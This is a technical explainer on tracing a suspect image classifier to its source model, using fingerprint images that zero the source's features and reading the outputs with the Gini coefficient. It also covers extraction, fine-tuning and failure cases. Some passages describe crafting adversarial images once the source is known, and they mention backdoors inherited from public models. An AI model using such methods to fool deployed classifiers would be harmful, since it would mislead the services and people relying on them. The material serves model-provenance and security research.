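# Identifying the Source Model of a Suspect Classifier by Fingerprinting and the Gini Coefficient

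## Tracing a suspect classifier to its source: the task and the terms

Model fingerprinting is a set of techniques for determining whether one trained machine-learning model derives from another, and from which one. An investigator sends chosen inputs to the suspect model and checks its outputs for traces of a known model. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, because developers often build these by adapting a large public model. The best-known test for identifying the source model uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists apply to wealth.

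Suppose a company runs a website that names the flowers in photographs, and outsiders can only upload pictures and read the answers. In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) built such a classifier to test whether an outsider could work out which model it came from. They followed a Google tutorial that starts from InceptionV3, Google's public image model, and trained the result to tell five kinds of flower apart, with 89.3% accuracy. Then they queried it as an outsider would, using fingerprint images, each made in advance for one public model that might have been the original. For each answer they computed the Gini coefficient of the class probabilities (the output Gini), which is 0 when all classes are equally likely and close to 1 when one class has nearly all the probability. The image made for the 2015 release of InceptionV3 gave 0.061, which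 identified that release as the original, while every other image gave more than 0.4063.

The suspect classifier is the model whose origin is in question. The source model is the one that someone copied, fine-tuned or extracted to produce the suspect. Papers on transfer learning, which adapts an existing model to a new task, call the suspect the "student" and the source the "teacher".

### What a classifier returns

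An image classifier works in two stages. Its early layers, the feature extractor, turn a picture into a list of numbers called features. The last layer combines the features into one raw score per class, called a logit. Most classifiers then convert the logits z into probabilities with the softmax function, where C is the number of classes:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_C))

If the logits for daisy, dandelion, rose, sunflower and tulip are 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, the probabilities are 0.811, 0.110, 0.040, 0.024 and 0.015. The top label is the class with the highest probability, here daisy.

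Each step discards information. Converting logits to probabilities loses any constant added to all the logits, which matters little to an investigator. Keeping only the top label loses much more that she could use. For example, logits of 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 give daisy a probability of 0.216 and each other flower 0.196. The top label is daisy even though the classifier is close to undecided. The output Gini picks up nearly flat probabilities like these, but an investigator can't see them if the service shows only the label.

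In *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021) distinguish services that return the full output, services that add noise to the probabilities without changing the top label, and services that return only the top label. They designed their test for the last case. It uses fingerprint pairs, each made of two different-looking inputs to which one candidate's feature extractor gives nearly the same features. The test counts how often the suspect gives both inputs in a pair the same label. It also covers the noisy case, because the noise never changes the top label. Some commercial services return a ranked list of the top three or five classes without probabilities, which reveals more than the top label but less than the full output.

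The investigator has black-box access to the suspect classifier, which means she can submit inputs and read outputs but cannot see the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the architecture or the training data. She needs white-box access, meaning a full view of the internals, to each model she tests as a possible source, because she makes the fingerprint images from that model's features. Wang and colleagues consider this realistic because the popular source models are public. They argue that an investigator could get access even to a proprietary model by posing as a customer who wants to build on it.

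### How a suspect can derive from a source

The simplest way to reuse a classifier is to copy it exactly. Someone leaks or steals the file of weights and puts it behind a new service. The copy has the same weights and features as the original and gives the same answer for every picture. Quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) and pruning (setting the least important ones to zero) can help a thief disguise the copy or an engineer shrink it for a phone. Both shift the answers slightly, with the largest shifts for pictures near the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one label to another. Many fingerprints use inputs close to that boundary because its position differs between separately trained models.

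In transfer learning, the developer keeps a trained model's feature extractor and replaces its last layer. This avoids training a large model from scratch, which few small firms have the resources to do. Wang and colleagues report that InceptionV3 took two weeks of training on eight graphics processors and about 1.28 million labelled images. A tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, starts instead from MobileNetV2, another public model, whose extractor turns each picture into 1,280 features. The developer freezes the extractor, leaving its 2,257,984 weights unchanged, and trains a new last layer to recognise five types of flower. That layer has 1,280 × 5 weights and five constants, or 6,405 numbers in all, about 0.3% of the finished model.

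This kind of suspect computes exactly the same features as its source for any picture, but it does not keep the source's labels because its new layer has its own classes. Wang and colleagues crafted pictures, tuned to the source's last layer, that made the source misclassify. When they passed these pictures to classifiers built on the source, fewer than 0.3% caused an error. A fingerprint for such a suspect therefore has to target the features.

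Fine-tuning also changes some or all of the copied weights. Wang and colleagues describe the whole range with one number, K, the number of frozen layers. The developer copies the first N − 1 layers of an N-layer source, adds a new last layer, and freezes the first K layers. Training then changes only the last layer when K = N − 1 and every layer when K = 0, which is full fine-tuning. The source's features stay exactly the same up to layer K and only approximately the same after it.

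The investigator can sometimes guess K from the task. For a suspect that recognises 65 faces, built on a source trained on faces, Wang and colleagues got 98.55% accuracy by freezing all but the last layer and 75.85% by fine-tuning every layer, so a sensible developer would freeze those layers. For a traffic-sign classifier built on a general image model, freezing all but the last layer gave 62.51%, and freezing ten of the sixteen layers gave 96.16%. The choice is less clear for flowers. On a set of 102 flower classes, training only the last layer gave 43.63% with one public source and 82.25% with another. TensorFlow's tutorial *Retraining an Image Classifier*, which also uses five kinds of flower, leaves the choice open by making fine-tuning optional.

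The label "fine-tuned" also doesn't indicate how far the weights moved. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned all layers of one suspect, gently and briefly, and then attacked it with images computed from the source's features. The attack succeeded 87.4% of the time, against 88.0% when the copied layers stayed frozen, so the suspect's features had evidently hardly changed.

A developer can also keep the extractor but change the task, so that the suspect draws boxes around objects or outlines them instead of only labeling them. Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this cross-task repurposing in *UniReFP*. The features largely survive, but there may be no class label left to compare, which makes most existing fingerprints unusable.

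In model extraction, by contrast, the copier never touches the weights. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, describe how the copier repeatedly queries the source, collects its answers and trains a substitute model to reproduce them. The substitute can have a different architecture, and it develops its own features. It inherits only the source's behaviour, and only to the extent that training reproduces it. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, conclude that when the copier reuses only the source's labels, a fingerprint can reach the copy only through those labels.

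This makes extracted copies much harder to catch. *Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) compared six fingerprinting methods, allowing each 100 queries and a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. All six caught every exact copy and every fine-tuned one. The weakest method caught 7% of the copies trained only on the source's labels, and the best caught 59%.

The remaining possibility is that somebody trained the suspect from scratch, so it has no source. Two models trained on the same data end up different because their starting weights are random. Fingerprinting depends on that difference, but it hardly shows on ordinary pictures. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *ModelDiff* that unrelated classifiers give similar outputs for a normal photograph of a cat, so agreement on easy pictures is poor evidence of copying.

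### Fingerprint or watermark, identification or verification

An investigator finds a fingerprint in a finished model, whereas a watermark is a secret message or response that the owner embeds during training and can later retrieve with a key. *Copy, Right?* (2021) describes watermarking as invasive for this reason. Watermarking also depends on how well the model memorises the mark and whether the mark survives later changes to the model. Lukas and colleagues add that embedding a mark may reduce the model's accuracy. Fingerprinting does not change the model, and it works on models that their owners released years ago without a watermark. However, Godinot and colleagues note that fingerprinting, unlike watermarking, has no theoretical bound on false alarms, so its error rates have to be measured in experiments on models of known origin.

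Fingerprints can be used for verification or identification. Verification means deciding whether a suspect was built on the owner's model. Most of the literature covers this task; in *LiteGuard* (2026), for instance, the owner decides whether a suspect is a pirated version of her model or an independently trained one. Identification means finding which of several models the suspect came from, as in the flower case. *FBI* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) separates the two tasks and calls verification "detection".

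An investigator could identify the source by verifying candidates one at a time. With n equally likely candidates, this takes an average of (n − 1)/2 failed tests before the successful one, or three with seven candidates. Maho and colleagues found it quicker to choose each picture so that the answer eliminates as many candidates as possible, and they often needed fewer than three queries. However, their suspects still used the source's 1,000 classes. If a suspect has its own set of five flower labels, its answers can't be compared directly with the candidates' answers in this way.

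The candidate pool is the set of models that the investigator can test as possible sources. In a closed pool, she knows that the true source is among them. In an open pool, the true source may be missing, or the suspect may have no source at all. Maho and colleagues call these settings a "walled garden" and an "open world", though their open world also includes unknown modifications of a known model. Wang and colleagues assume a closed pool, reasoning that only a few good public models exist for any common task.

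In a closed pool, where the source is assumed to be among the candidates, the investigator can simply name the candidate with the best score, however poor that score is. In an open pool, she also needs a threshold below which she names no candidate, and the threshold will sometimes fail. Chen and colleagues tested theirs on 18 suspects whose source they had left out of the pool and 36 trained from scratch, so the right answer was always "none of these". Their method gave that answer for 44 of the 54 suspects and wrongly named a candidate for the other ten.

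### Who asks, and why

Owners want to know whether a suspect classifier came from their model because a copy may breach a licence or undercut their business. Some also want to know what others do with their work. Chen and colleagues give the example of an owner who does not want her model turned into a weapons classifier.

Auditors want to know a classifier's source model because the classifier can inherit that model's faults along with its features. If a public model has a backdoor, a hidden response that its maker can trigger, classifiers built on it may have the backdoor too, and someone has to find and warn the people who run them. Li and colleagues tried a small search of this kind. They collected 35 models from 20,000 Android apps and measured how similar each was to one popular public model. The results were consistent with what the models' file names suggested.

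An attacker wants to identify the source because knowing it makes the suspect easier to fool. The attacker takes a picture of one flower and alters it slightly until the source's extractor gives it the features of another. The suspect's layers after the extractor receive only these features, so the suspect names the second flower. After using the fingerprint to identify the source, Wang and colleagues fooled the five-flower classifier described at the start with 96.5% of such pictures. A company can therefore have an honest reason not to disclose its source, and Chen and colleagues count the choice of source as part of the company's intellectual property.

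For all three kinds of investigator, the method depends on what the suspect classifier returns and how it may have been derived from the source model.

| What the suspect returns | How it may derive from the source | What survives | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | Frozen feature extractor, new last layer | Features, exactly | Image that brings the source's features to zero, read with the output Gini (Wang and colleagues) |
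| Top label, or noisy probabilities | Frozen extractor, or light fine-tuning | Features, exactly or nearly | Fingerprint pairs (Chen and colleagues) |
| One or more top labels, in the source's own classes | Exact, quantized or pruned copy | Nearly all behaviour | Well-chosen ordinary pictures (Maho and colleagues), or inputs near the decision boundary |
| Top label, in the source's own classes | Model extraction | Part of the behaviour | Inputs on which only copies repeat the source's mistakes (Lukas and colleagues) |
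| Boxes or outlines | Copied extractor, new task | Features, largely | Groups of images that should draw consistent answers (Geng and colleagues) |
| Probabilities or top label, in new classes | Heavy fine-tuning of all layers | Features, much altered | None that is dependable |

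## Making a fingerprint image for each candidate

Wang and colleagues designed their fingerprint image for suspects with a frozen feature extractor and a new last layer. The investigator can't see the new layer's weights, so she finds an image that makes all of the layer's inputs zero, which keeps the weights from affecting the output.

### What the last layer does with zero features

Write T(x) for the list of features that the source's extractor computes from a picture x. The suspect's last layer turns them into logits:

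S(x) = W·T(x) + B

Here W is a table of weights with one row per class, and the bias B is a list with one constant per class. The investigator knows neither. Wang and colleagues look for an image that makes every feature zero. The term W·T(x) is then zero whatever W contains, which leaves S(x) = B. If the entries of B are nearly equal, softmax turns them into nearly equal probabilities.

A suspect built on a different model has a different extractor, and an image that brings one extractor's output to zero need not do the same to another's. This suspect's last layer therefore receives ordinary features and usually gives a confident answer. The algebra doesn't guarantee this, because it depends on how much the candidates' extractors differ, which Wang and colleagues checked by experiment. Their images separated even the two public releases of InceptionV3, which differ only in their weights.

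Suppose a toy suspect has two features and three classes, the rows of W are (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), and B is (0.02, −0.01, 0). With features (3, 0.5), the logit of class 1 is 2 × 3 + 0 × 0.5 + 0.02 = 6.02.

| Features | Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.02, −0.01, 0 | 0.339, 0.329, 0.332 |
| (0.1, 0.05) | 0.22, 0.04, −0.05 | 0.385, 0.321, 0.294 |
| (3, 0.5) | 6.02, 0.49, −2.50 | 0.996, 0.004, 0.0002 |

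The middle row matters in practice because a search rarely gets the features to exactly zero. The small values that remain shift the probabilities slightly, but the output is still easy to distinguish from the confident one in the last row. But the top label is class 1 in all three rows, so the method fails if the service returns only labels.

Zero is also a convenient target because the investigator knows roughly what the suspect's output should look like before she sends the image. She could instead match the features of any other picture, as Wang and colleagues do in their misclassification attack. This works even for networks such as ResNet50 whose shortcuts skip layers, provided that the features match at the end of a whole block. But she can't predict what an unknown W will do with those features, so she would have to send the suspect both pictures and compare the outputs.

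### Searching for the picture

The investigator has the candidate's extractor, so she can search on her own computer without sending the suspect anything. She wants to make this quantity as small as possible, where d is the number of features:

L(x) = T_1(x)² + T_2(x)² + … + T_d(x)²

L is the squared distance between the picture's features and zero. She starts from some picture and computes its features. She then uses backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks, to compute how L would change if each pixel value were raised slightly. She repeatedly moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that lowers L. This is gradient descent, applied to the pixels while the weights stay fixed. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values to adjust, and MobileNetV2 has only 1,280 features, so there are many ways to change the picture to lower L.

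Left alone, gradient descent will happily push a pixel to −40 or 300, and no image file can store that. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by searching over a new variable w_i for each pixel value x_i:

x_i = (255/2) · (tanh(w_i) + 1)

The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so x_i stays between 0 and 255 whatever value the search gives w_i. When w_i is 0, the pixel value is 127.5, a middle grey. When w_i is 2, it is about 250, and larger values of w_i only bring it closer to 255.

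The substitution comes from Carlini and Wagner, who compared it with two simpler methods in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). One clips illegal values to the nearest legal one after every step, which disturbs optimisers that carry momentum from earlier steps. The other leaves the values unrestricted and clips them only inside the formula for L. A pixel that has drifted far past the limit then has a gradient of zero, so the gradient can't steer it back. The tanh substitution replaces this hard cutoff with a smooth one. In their tests, though, the choice among the three methods made little difference to the quality of the results once they had a good objective.

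The pixel values still have to be whole numbers. Carlini and Wagner search over continuous values and round at the end, which makes the result slightly worse. When the difference matters, they correct it by changing one pixel value at a time. In a fingerprint image, rounding leaves the features near zero instead of at zero, as in the middle row of the table.

Wang and colleagues used the same optimiser for the fingerprint images as for their misclassifying pictures and changed only the target, to a list of zeros. For the misclassifying pictures, they ran 2,000 steps of Adadelta, a form of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes, which took about two minutes per picture on one graphics card. They also added a penalty, λ · max(d(x, x₀) − P, 0)², where d measures how different the new picture x looks from the original x₀, P is the difference allowed and λ sets how strictly the penalty applies.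 An attacker needs this penalty because the altered picture must still look like the original to a person, but an investigator can leave it out because it doesn't matter if a fingerprint image looks like static.

She can also choose the starting picture. Chen and colleagues use the same substitution to make their fingerprint pairs. They start with every w_i at 0, which gives a plain grey square, and run Adam, another adaptive optimiser, for 30,000 steps.

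Gradient descent can get stuck at a point where every small change makes L larger, even though a much better image exists elsewhere. Carlini and Wagner therefore run the search from several random starting points. Wang and colleagues made ten fingerprint images for each candidate and averaged the suspect's output Gini over them, so the result doesn't depend on one poor image. Seven candidates require 70 images, which take two hours and twenty minutes to compute at two minutes each, and testing a suspect takes 70 queries. The images depend only on the candidates, so the investigator can reuse them on the next suspect.

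### What the investigator needs

The investigator needs white-box access to each candidate because the search backpropagates through its weights. She needs only the class probabilities from the suspect. She doesn't need to know what the classes mean, because a flat probability distribution looks the same whether they are flowers or traffic signs.

The search can be done without the candidates' weights, but it takes many more queries. Some companies don't release their extractor but sell access to it, so a customer can upload a picture and get the features back. In *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024) showed how to search under these conditions. They start from random pixels, change the whole picture slightly in a random direction, then change the original by the same amount in the opposite direction, and get the candidate's features for both versions. The difference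 between the two distances from the target gives the slope in that direction. Averaging over 100 random directions gives a usable estimate of the gradient, and they take 100 steps.

That makes 20,000 queries per picture. They made 50 pictures for each candidate, so each candidate took a million queries, or about $100 at the prices they assume. They aim for each picture to have the same features as a real photograph, instead of features of zero, so they compare the suspect's outputs for the two. They identified the right extractor for 16 of 18 image classifiers and named none for the other two.

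### Where the fingerprint fails

The derivation assumes that the developer froze every layer except the last. If training also changed earlier layers, the suspect no longer computes T(x). The image that gives the candidate zero features may then give the suspect features far from zero, and the suspect's answer can be as confident as it would be if the candidate were wrong. Wang and colleagues tried their fingerprint images on two suspects of this kind, and the answers were never close to flat.

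A developer may also freeze the whole extractor but put two new layers on top of it. Suppose the lower one computes h = ReLU(W₁·T(x) + B₁), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the upper one computes W₂·h + B₂. When the features T(x) are zero, the output is W₂·ReLU(B₁) + B₂. This doesn't depend on the image, so every fingerprint image for the true source still gets the same answer. Whether that answer is flat across classes now depends on the second layer's weights as well as on the biases. If the entries of B₁ are tiny, the W₂ term adds little and the test should still work.

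The features also have to be able to reach zero. This is easy in the convolutional networks that Wang and colleagues used, because their extractors end in a ReLU, and a feature is exactly zero once the number going into the ReLU is negative. Many newer image models are transformers, which use layer normalization. If an extractor ends with this step, zero is usually out of reach. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives the formula, here for entry i of a list v:

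LN(v)_i = γ_i · (v_i − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β_i

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the entries of v, γ and β are learned in training, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) shows that without γ, β and ε, the result always has length √d, where d is the number of entries. With 768 features, the length is 27.7 for every image, so the search can change the feature vector's direction but can't shrink it.

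Restoring the constants allows only a narrow exception. If all entries of v are equal, the fraction is zero and the features equal β. But ε is so small that the entries would have to be almost identical, and the suspect would then compute W·β + B, which depends on the unknown W. For such a candidate, it is better to aim for the features of a real picture. The pool of Fu and colleagues included one transformer, CLIP ViT-L/14, and they identified it as the source in all three classifiers that used it.

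The method needs the entries of the bias B to be nearly equal. They don't need to be small, though people often say so, because softmax ignores a constant added to all of them. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that the entries are nearly equal and tested this by feeding zeros into the last layers of their seven suspects, which gave almost perfectly even outputs. However, some of those suspects had very even training data. The face classifier, for instance, had 90 pictures of each of its 65 people.

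Uneven data can produce an uneven bias, and some developers set one deliberately. In *A recipe for training neural networks*, Karpathy (2019) advises setting the last layer's bias at the start so that the untrained network predicts each class as often as it occurs, which speeds up training. In *Initialize bias using class probabilities*, a developer on PyTorch's forum asks how to do this for classes with 10, 100 and 900 examples.

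Suppose a suspect has three classes that make up 1%, 9% and 90% of its data, and its bias still matches those shares after training. Zero features then give probabilities of 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90. Even though the fingerprint image has worked perfectly, the investigator sees a confident answer and rejects the true source. All ten images for that candidate should give almost the same three probabilities, but this is only a weak clue to the match. Chen and colleagues found that classifiers often put pictures of random noise into the same class, so strange pictures can get the same response even when the features don't match.

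Finally, the investigator has to know what happens to a picture between the upload and the extractor. Most services resize the picture and rescale its pixel values, and some crop it. If she guesses these steps wrongly, the extractor receives a different picture from the one she optimised. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, measured this effect on a related kind of crafted picture, photographs altered to stop a face recogniser from matching a person. They changed how the pictures were prepared but kept the same recogniser. In the worst case, pictures that always worked with the face-cropping program they were made for worked 22% of the time with another. The resizing method made little difference.

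Face cropping is an extreme case, and an ordinary image classifier will probably alter the image less. Chen and colleagues assume that the investigator knows the preparation steps, since a service's documentation normally describes the input format. She can also submit each image at the size its candidate expects, such as 299 by 299 pixels for InceptionV3 and 224 by 224 for VGG16, so that the service doesn't resize the image made for the true source. If she is still unsure, she can use a method from Croft and colleagues, who averaged the objective at every step of the search over nine versions of the picture, five cropped and four resized in different ways. This raised the success of their pictures under unfamiliar preparation by up to 27%.

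### Lowering the spread to test an object detector

An object detector draws a box around each thing it finds and attaches a class and a confidence score. It may not return a full list of class probabilities, in which case the investigator can't check whether those probabilities are flat. But detectors have source models too. Most mainstream detectors take their first layers from well-known image classifiers, according to *The Cost of Learning from the Best*, a talk by Wei, Zhang and colleagues at the security conference Black Hat Asia 2019. The talk presented a fingerprint that needs only the confidence score.

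The method starts with a photograph that the detector recognises, such as one of a cat. For each candidate extractor, it alters the photograph to reduce the spread of the values in one of the extractor's last few layers. The spread can be measured by the standard deviation or the Gini coefficient (a different quantity from the output Gini). The method then sends the altered photographs to the detector and measures how the score changes. In the cat example, the score fell from 0.89 to 0.41. The experiment compared 14 extractors to find those whose altered photographs lowered the score most.

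This search makes the internal values equal, but not necessarily zero. Two of the talk's presenters, Yantao Lu and Yunhan Jia, later explained with other co-authors why this should still lower the score, in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (2019). They consider the logit of the winning class, which is that class's row of weights multiplied by the features. The class wins because its large weights tend to fall on large features, so the weights and features have a positive covariance. Moving all the features towards their average weakens this match and lowers the logit by an amount proportional to the covariance.

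The toy suspect's features (3, 0.5) have an average of 1.75. Replacing both with 1.75 lowers the logit of class 1 from 6.02 to 3.52 and its probability from 0.996 to 0.835. The probability stays well above the 0.339 that zero features would give, because the rows of W have different sums and equal features therefore still produce different logits. The investigator can't say in advance how low the probability should go for the true source, so she has to compare the drops across candidates.

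These pictures also work on models they weren't made for, which makes that comparison harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues wanted this effect, and used photographs altered with VGG16 alone to degrade detectors built on DarkNet, ResNet50 and MobileNet. The effect is useful to an attacker, but it means that a wrong candidate can lower the score too. Wei and colleagues also ran their comparison on a cloud service whose extractor was hidden, so they couldn't check the result against a known answer, whereas Wang and colleagues built their own suspects and knew the source of each.

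The choice of layer gives the investigator some control over this. Lu and colleagues degraded other models the most by flattening VGG16's middle layers, and they attribute the effect to simple visual features that many networks share. The last few layers, which the talk used, hold features more specific to one model. Chen and colleagues likewise found that fingerprint pairs made from earlier layers produced more matches on suspects that came from other sources.

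## Reading the suspect's answer with the Gini coefficient

The suspect returns a list of class probabilities for each fingerprint image, and the investigator has to decide how flat that list is. Wang and colleagues measure this with the Gini coefficient. The investigator could judge three probabilities by eye but not a thousand, and she needs a single number anyway to average over ten images and compare candidates.

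### Computing the output Gini

Corrado Gini, an Italian statistician, published the coefficient in 1912. To apply it to a country's incomes, economists add up the income gaps between every pair of people, then divide by the number of people times their total income.

The output Gini treats classes as people and probabilities as incomes. The probabilities add up to 1, so the total drops out, and for n classes:

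G = (1/n) · Σ |p_i − p_j|, adding over every pair of classes once

A suspect with 1,000 classes has 499,500 pairs, so it is quicker to sort the probabilities from smallest, p(1), to largest, p(n). The i-th probability is the larger member of i − 1 pairs and the smaller member of n − i pairs. It therefore counts i − 1 times with a plus sign and n − i times with a minus sign, which makes 2i − n − 1 in all. Adding up these terms gives the usual formula:

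G = (2/n) · Σ i·p(i) − (n + 1)/n

The toy suspect from the previous section has three classes. When its features are zero, as they are for a perfect fingerprint image of the true source, its sorted probabilities are 0.329, 0.332 and 0.339. Σ i·p(i) is 0.329 + 2 × 0.332 + 3 × 0.339 = 2.010, so G is (2/3) × 2.010 − 4/3, or about 0.007. With the features (3, 0.5), which stand for a wrong candidate's image, the probabilities are 0.0002, 0.004 and 0.996, and G is about 0.664. The imperfect image, with features (0.1, 0.05), gives 0.061, which is far closer to 0.007 than to 0.664.

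With several images per candidate, the investigator should compute G for each image and then average the results, as Wang and colleagues did. If she averages the probabilities first, confident answers for different classes can cancel out. Suppose a five-class suspect is given five images and assigns all its probability to a different class for each one. G is 0.8 for every image, but the averaged probabilities are all equal, so their G is 0.

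### Gini impurity, entropy and standard deviation

Gini impurity, a different measure used in machine learning, moves in the opposite direction to the Gini coefficient. It is highest when the class probabilities are equal and zero when one class has all the probability. Its formula is 1 − Σ p_i², the chance that two random draws from those probabilities give different classes. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) uses it to sort test pictures so that people first check the ones a classifier probably got wrong.

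The toy suspect shows how easily the two could be confused. The table also includes entropy (−Σ p_i·ln p_i) and the standard deviation of the probabilities.

| Measure | Match (zero features) | Mismatch (features 3, 0.5) | Any flat output | All probability on one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.007 | 0.664 | 0 | 1 − 1/n |
| Gini impurity | 0.667 | 0.008 | 1 − 1/n | 0 |
| Entropy | 1.099 | 0.028 | ln n | 0 |
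| Standard deviation | 0.004 | 0.468 | 0 | √(n − 1)/n |

The first two rows are nearly opposite, so an investigator whose software function "gini" computes the wrong measure would accept the wrong candidates and reject the right one. She can check the function by giving it a list of equal values, for which the Gini coefficient is 0.

Entropy also moves in the opposite direction to the Gini coefficient, and it barely changes near a flat output. Between the perfect fingerprint image and the imperfect one, entropy falls only from 1.099 to 1.092, while the Gini coefficient rises from 0.007 to 0.061. Feng and colleagues call entropy almost equivalent to Gini impurity for their purpose, and an investigator could use either one with its own cut-off, but the small differences that matter here are easier to see with the Gini coefficient.

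The standard deviation of the class probabilities is lower when they are more even, as the test requires, but its maximum falls from 0.5 with two classes to 0.032 with a thousand. Accepting values below 0.1 would therefore accept every possible answer from a thousand-class suspect.

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, compared fifteen measures of how far a list of numbers concentrates its total in a few entries. Only the Gini coefficient met all six of their requirements, several of which come from the economics of wealth. The most useful requirement here is that repeating the whole list should leave the measure unchanged. If a designer splits each class of a two-class suspect into equal halves, an output of 0.8 and 0.2 becomes 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and the Gini coefficient stays at 0.3. Hurley and Rickard concede that not every application needs this property.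 Their entropy measures did badly, but those used squared or unscaled values, so the result doesn't count against the entropy of class probabilities.

### Why logits won't do

The investigator must compute the coefficient on probabilities, not logits. Wang and colleagues are somewhat unclear about this. They define the suspect's output as the values before softmax and describe measuring its dispersion, but they refer to output probabilities in the caption of their results chart.

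Logits can be negative, so the formula doesn't work on them. The toy suspect's logits for the matching image are 0.02, −0.01 and 0. The gaps between them add up to 0.06, and three times the sum of the logits is 0.03, so the Gini coefficient comes out as 2. For the mismatched image, with logits of 6.02, 0.49 and −2.50, it is 1.42. Both values are outside the normal range. They are also in the wrong order, since the lower value should belong to the more equal answer but belongs to the confident one.

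The value can also change when the probabilities don't. Adding 1 to each of the matching image's logits lowers it from 2 to 0.007. If the logits sum to zero, the coefficient is undefined because its formula divides by zero. Economists have the same difficulty when their data include people in debt, whose wealth can be negative. *Beware the Gini Index! A New Inequality Measure* (2021) lists values outside the range from 0 to 1 and a mean of zero among the coefficient's known limits.

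Hurley and Rickard avoid negative numbers by dropping the minus signs, which suits audio signals but would be a mistake here. A two-class suspect with logits of 5 and −5 gives its top class a probability of 0.99995. Without the minus sign, the two logits are equal, so the coefficient is 0, which is the value for a perfect match.

### The ceiling, and what a cut-off of 0.1 accepts

The output Gini is always less than 1. It is highest when the answer puts all the probability on one class, so that p(n) is 1 and the other probabilities are 0. The formula then gives (2/n) × n − (n + 1)/n = 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two classes and 0.999 for a thousand.

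The number of classes also changes the meaning of a low value. Suppose the top class has probability q and the others share the rest equally. The gaps then add up to nq − 1, and dividing by n gives:

G = q − 1/n

For a given top probability, G is smallest when the other classes share the rest equally, and it then equals the top probability minus 1/n. An answer can therefore score below 0.1, the cut-off that Wang and colleagues suggest, only if its top probability is below 0.1 + 1/n.

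| Classes | Ceiling of G | Equal share per class | Top probability at which G reaches 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 17 | 0.941 | 0.059 | 0.159 |
| 65 | 0.9846 | 0.015 | 0.115 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.101 |

With two classes, the cut-off accepts any output between 40/60 and 60/40, which is a fifth of all possible answers. A mildly undecided suspect could give such an output without any connection to the candidate. Averaging over ten images protects against this only if the ten answers vary independently, and strange pictures often get similar answers. With a thousand classes, such an accident is much less likely, but an answer can pass even when one class has 100 times its equal share.

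*Headphones on the wire* (2017) recommends dividing the coefficient by its maximum when there are few classes, so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. *Foundations of Descriptive and Inferential Statistics* (2013), a set of lecture notes, includes the same correction in the definition as a factor of n/(n − 1). With two classes, a cut-off of 0.1 on the corrected scale accepts only outputs between 45/55 and 55/45. With a thousand classes, the correction has little effect. It makes the top of the scale comparable between suspects, but a low value still has to be interpreted with the number of classes in mind.

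### The 2018 tests

Wang and colleagues built seven suspects from seven public models. One suspect recognised 65 faces, another told 1,000 people apart by their irises, and five sorted flowers into 17 kinds. They trained only the new last layer of each suspect, and every suspect classified more than 83% of its test pictures correctly. The seven public models also made up the candidate pool.

In the check of the bias, the output Gini was below 0.011 for all seven suspects. On 100 ordinary pictures from each suspect's own task, the scores ranged from 0.648 to 0.999, with a median of 0.941. This median is also the highest possible Gini for 17 classes, so many of the flower classifiers' answers must have been close to certain.

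The identification test used ten fingerprint images per candidate and gave 49 average Gini coefficients, seven for true sources and 42 for wrong candidates. The averages ranged from 0.004 to 0.058 for true sources and from 0.443 to 0.975 for wrong candidates. The true sources' averages were thus close to the values for the bias alone, and the remaining difference probably comes from features that the search left slightly above zero.

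Wang and colleagues then tested the two public releases of InceptionV3, from December 2015 and August 2016, and three suspects they built by following tutorials. Google's tutorial produces the five-flower classifier described at the start. Microsoft's produces a classifier for 102 kinds of flower, and they chose VGG16 as its source. PyTorch's produces a classifier that separates ants from bees, starting from a public model called ResNet18.

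| Test | Classes | True source | Wrong candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven suspects, seven candidates | 17, 65 or 1,000 | 0.004 to 0.058 | 0.443 to 0.975 |
| Two releases of InceptionV3 | Not stated | Below 0.075 | Above 0.751 |
| Google tutorial | 5 | 0.061 | Above 0.4063 |
| Microsoft tutorial | 102 | 0.0045 | Not reported |
| PyTorch tutorial | 2 | 0.004 | Not reported |

The true source had the lowest score every time, usually by a wide margin. This held even for the two InceptionV3 releases, so an investigator can tell which release a developer downloaded.

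The ants-and-bees result is harder to judge. With two classes, a Gini coefficient of 0.004 means probabilities of 50.4% and 49.6%, almost an even split. But a wrong candidate could score at most 0.5, and Wang and colleagues don't report what the wrong candidates scored.

They suggest the cut-off of 0.1 based on the seven-suspect test and the two InceptionV3 releases, and say only that it seems good. The three tutorial suspects then scored below it too. No reported score in any of these tests lies between 0.075 and 0.406, so a cut-off of 0.2 or 0.3 would have worked just as well. The choice would matter for suspects that score inside that gap.

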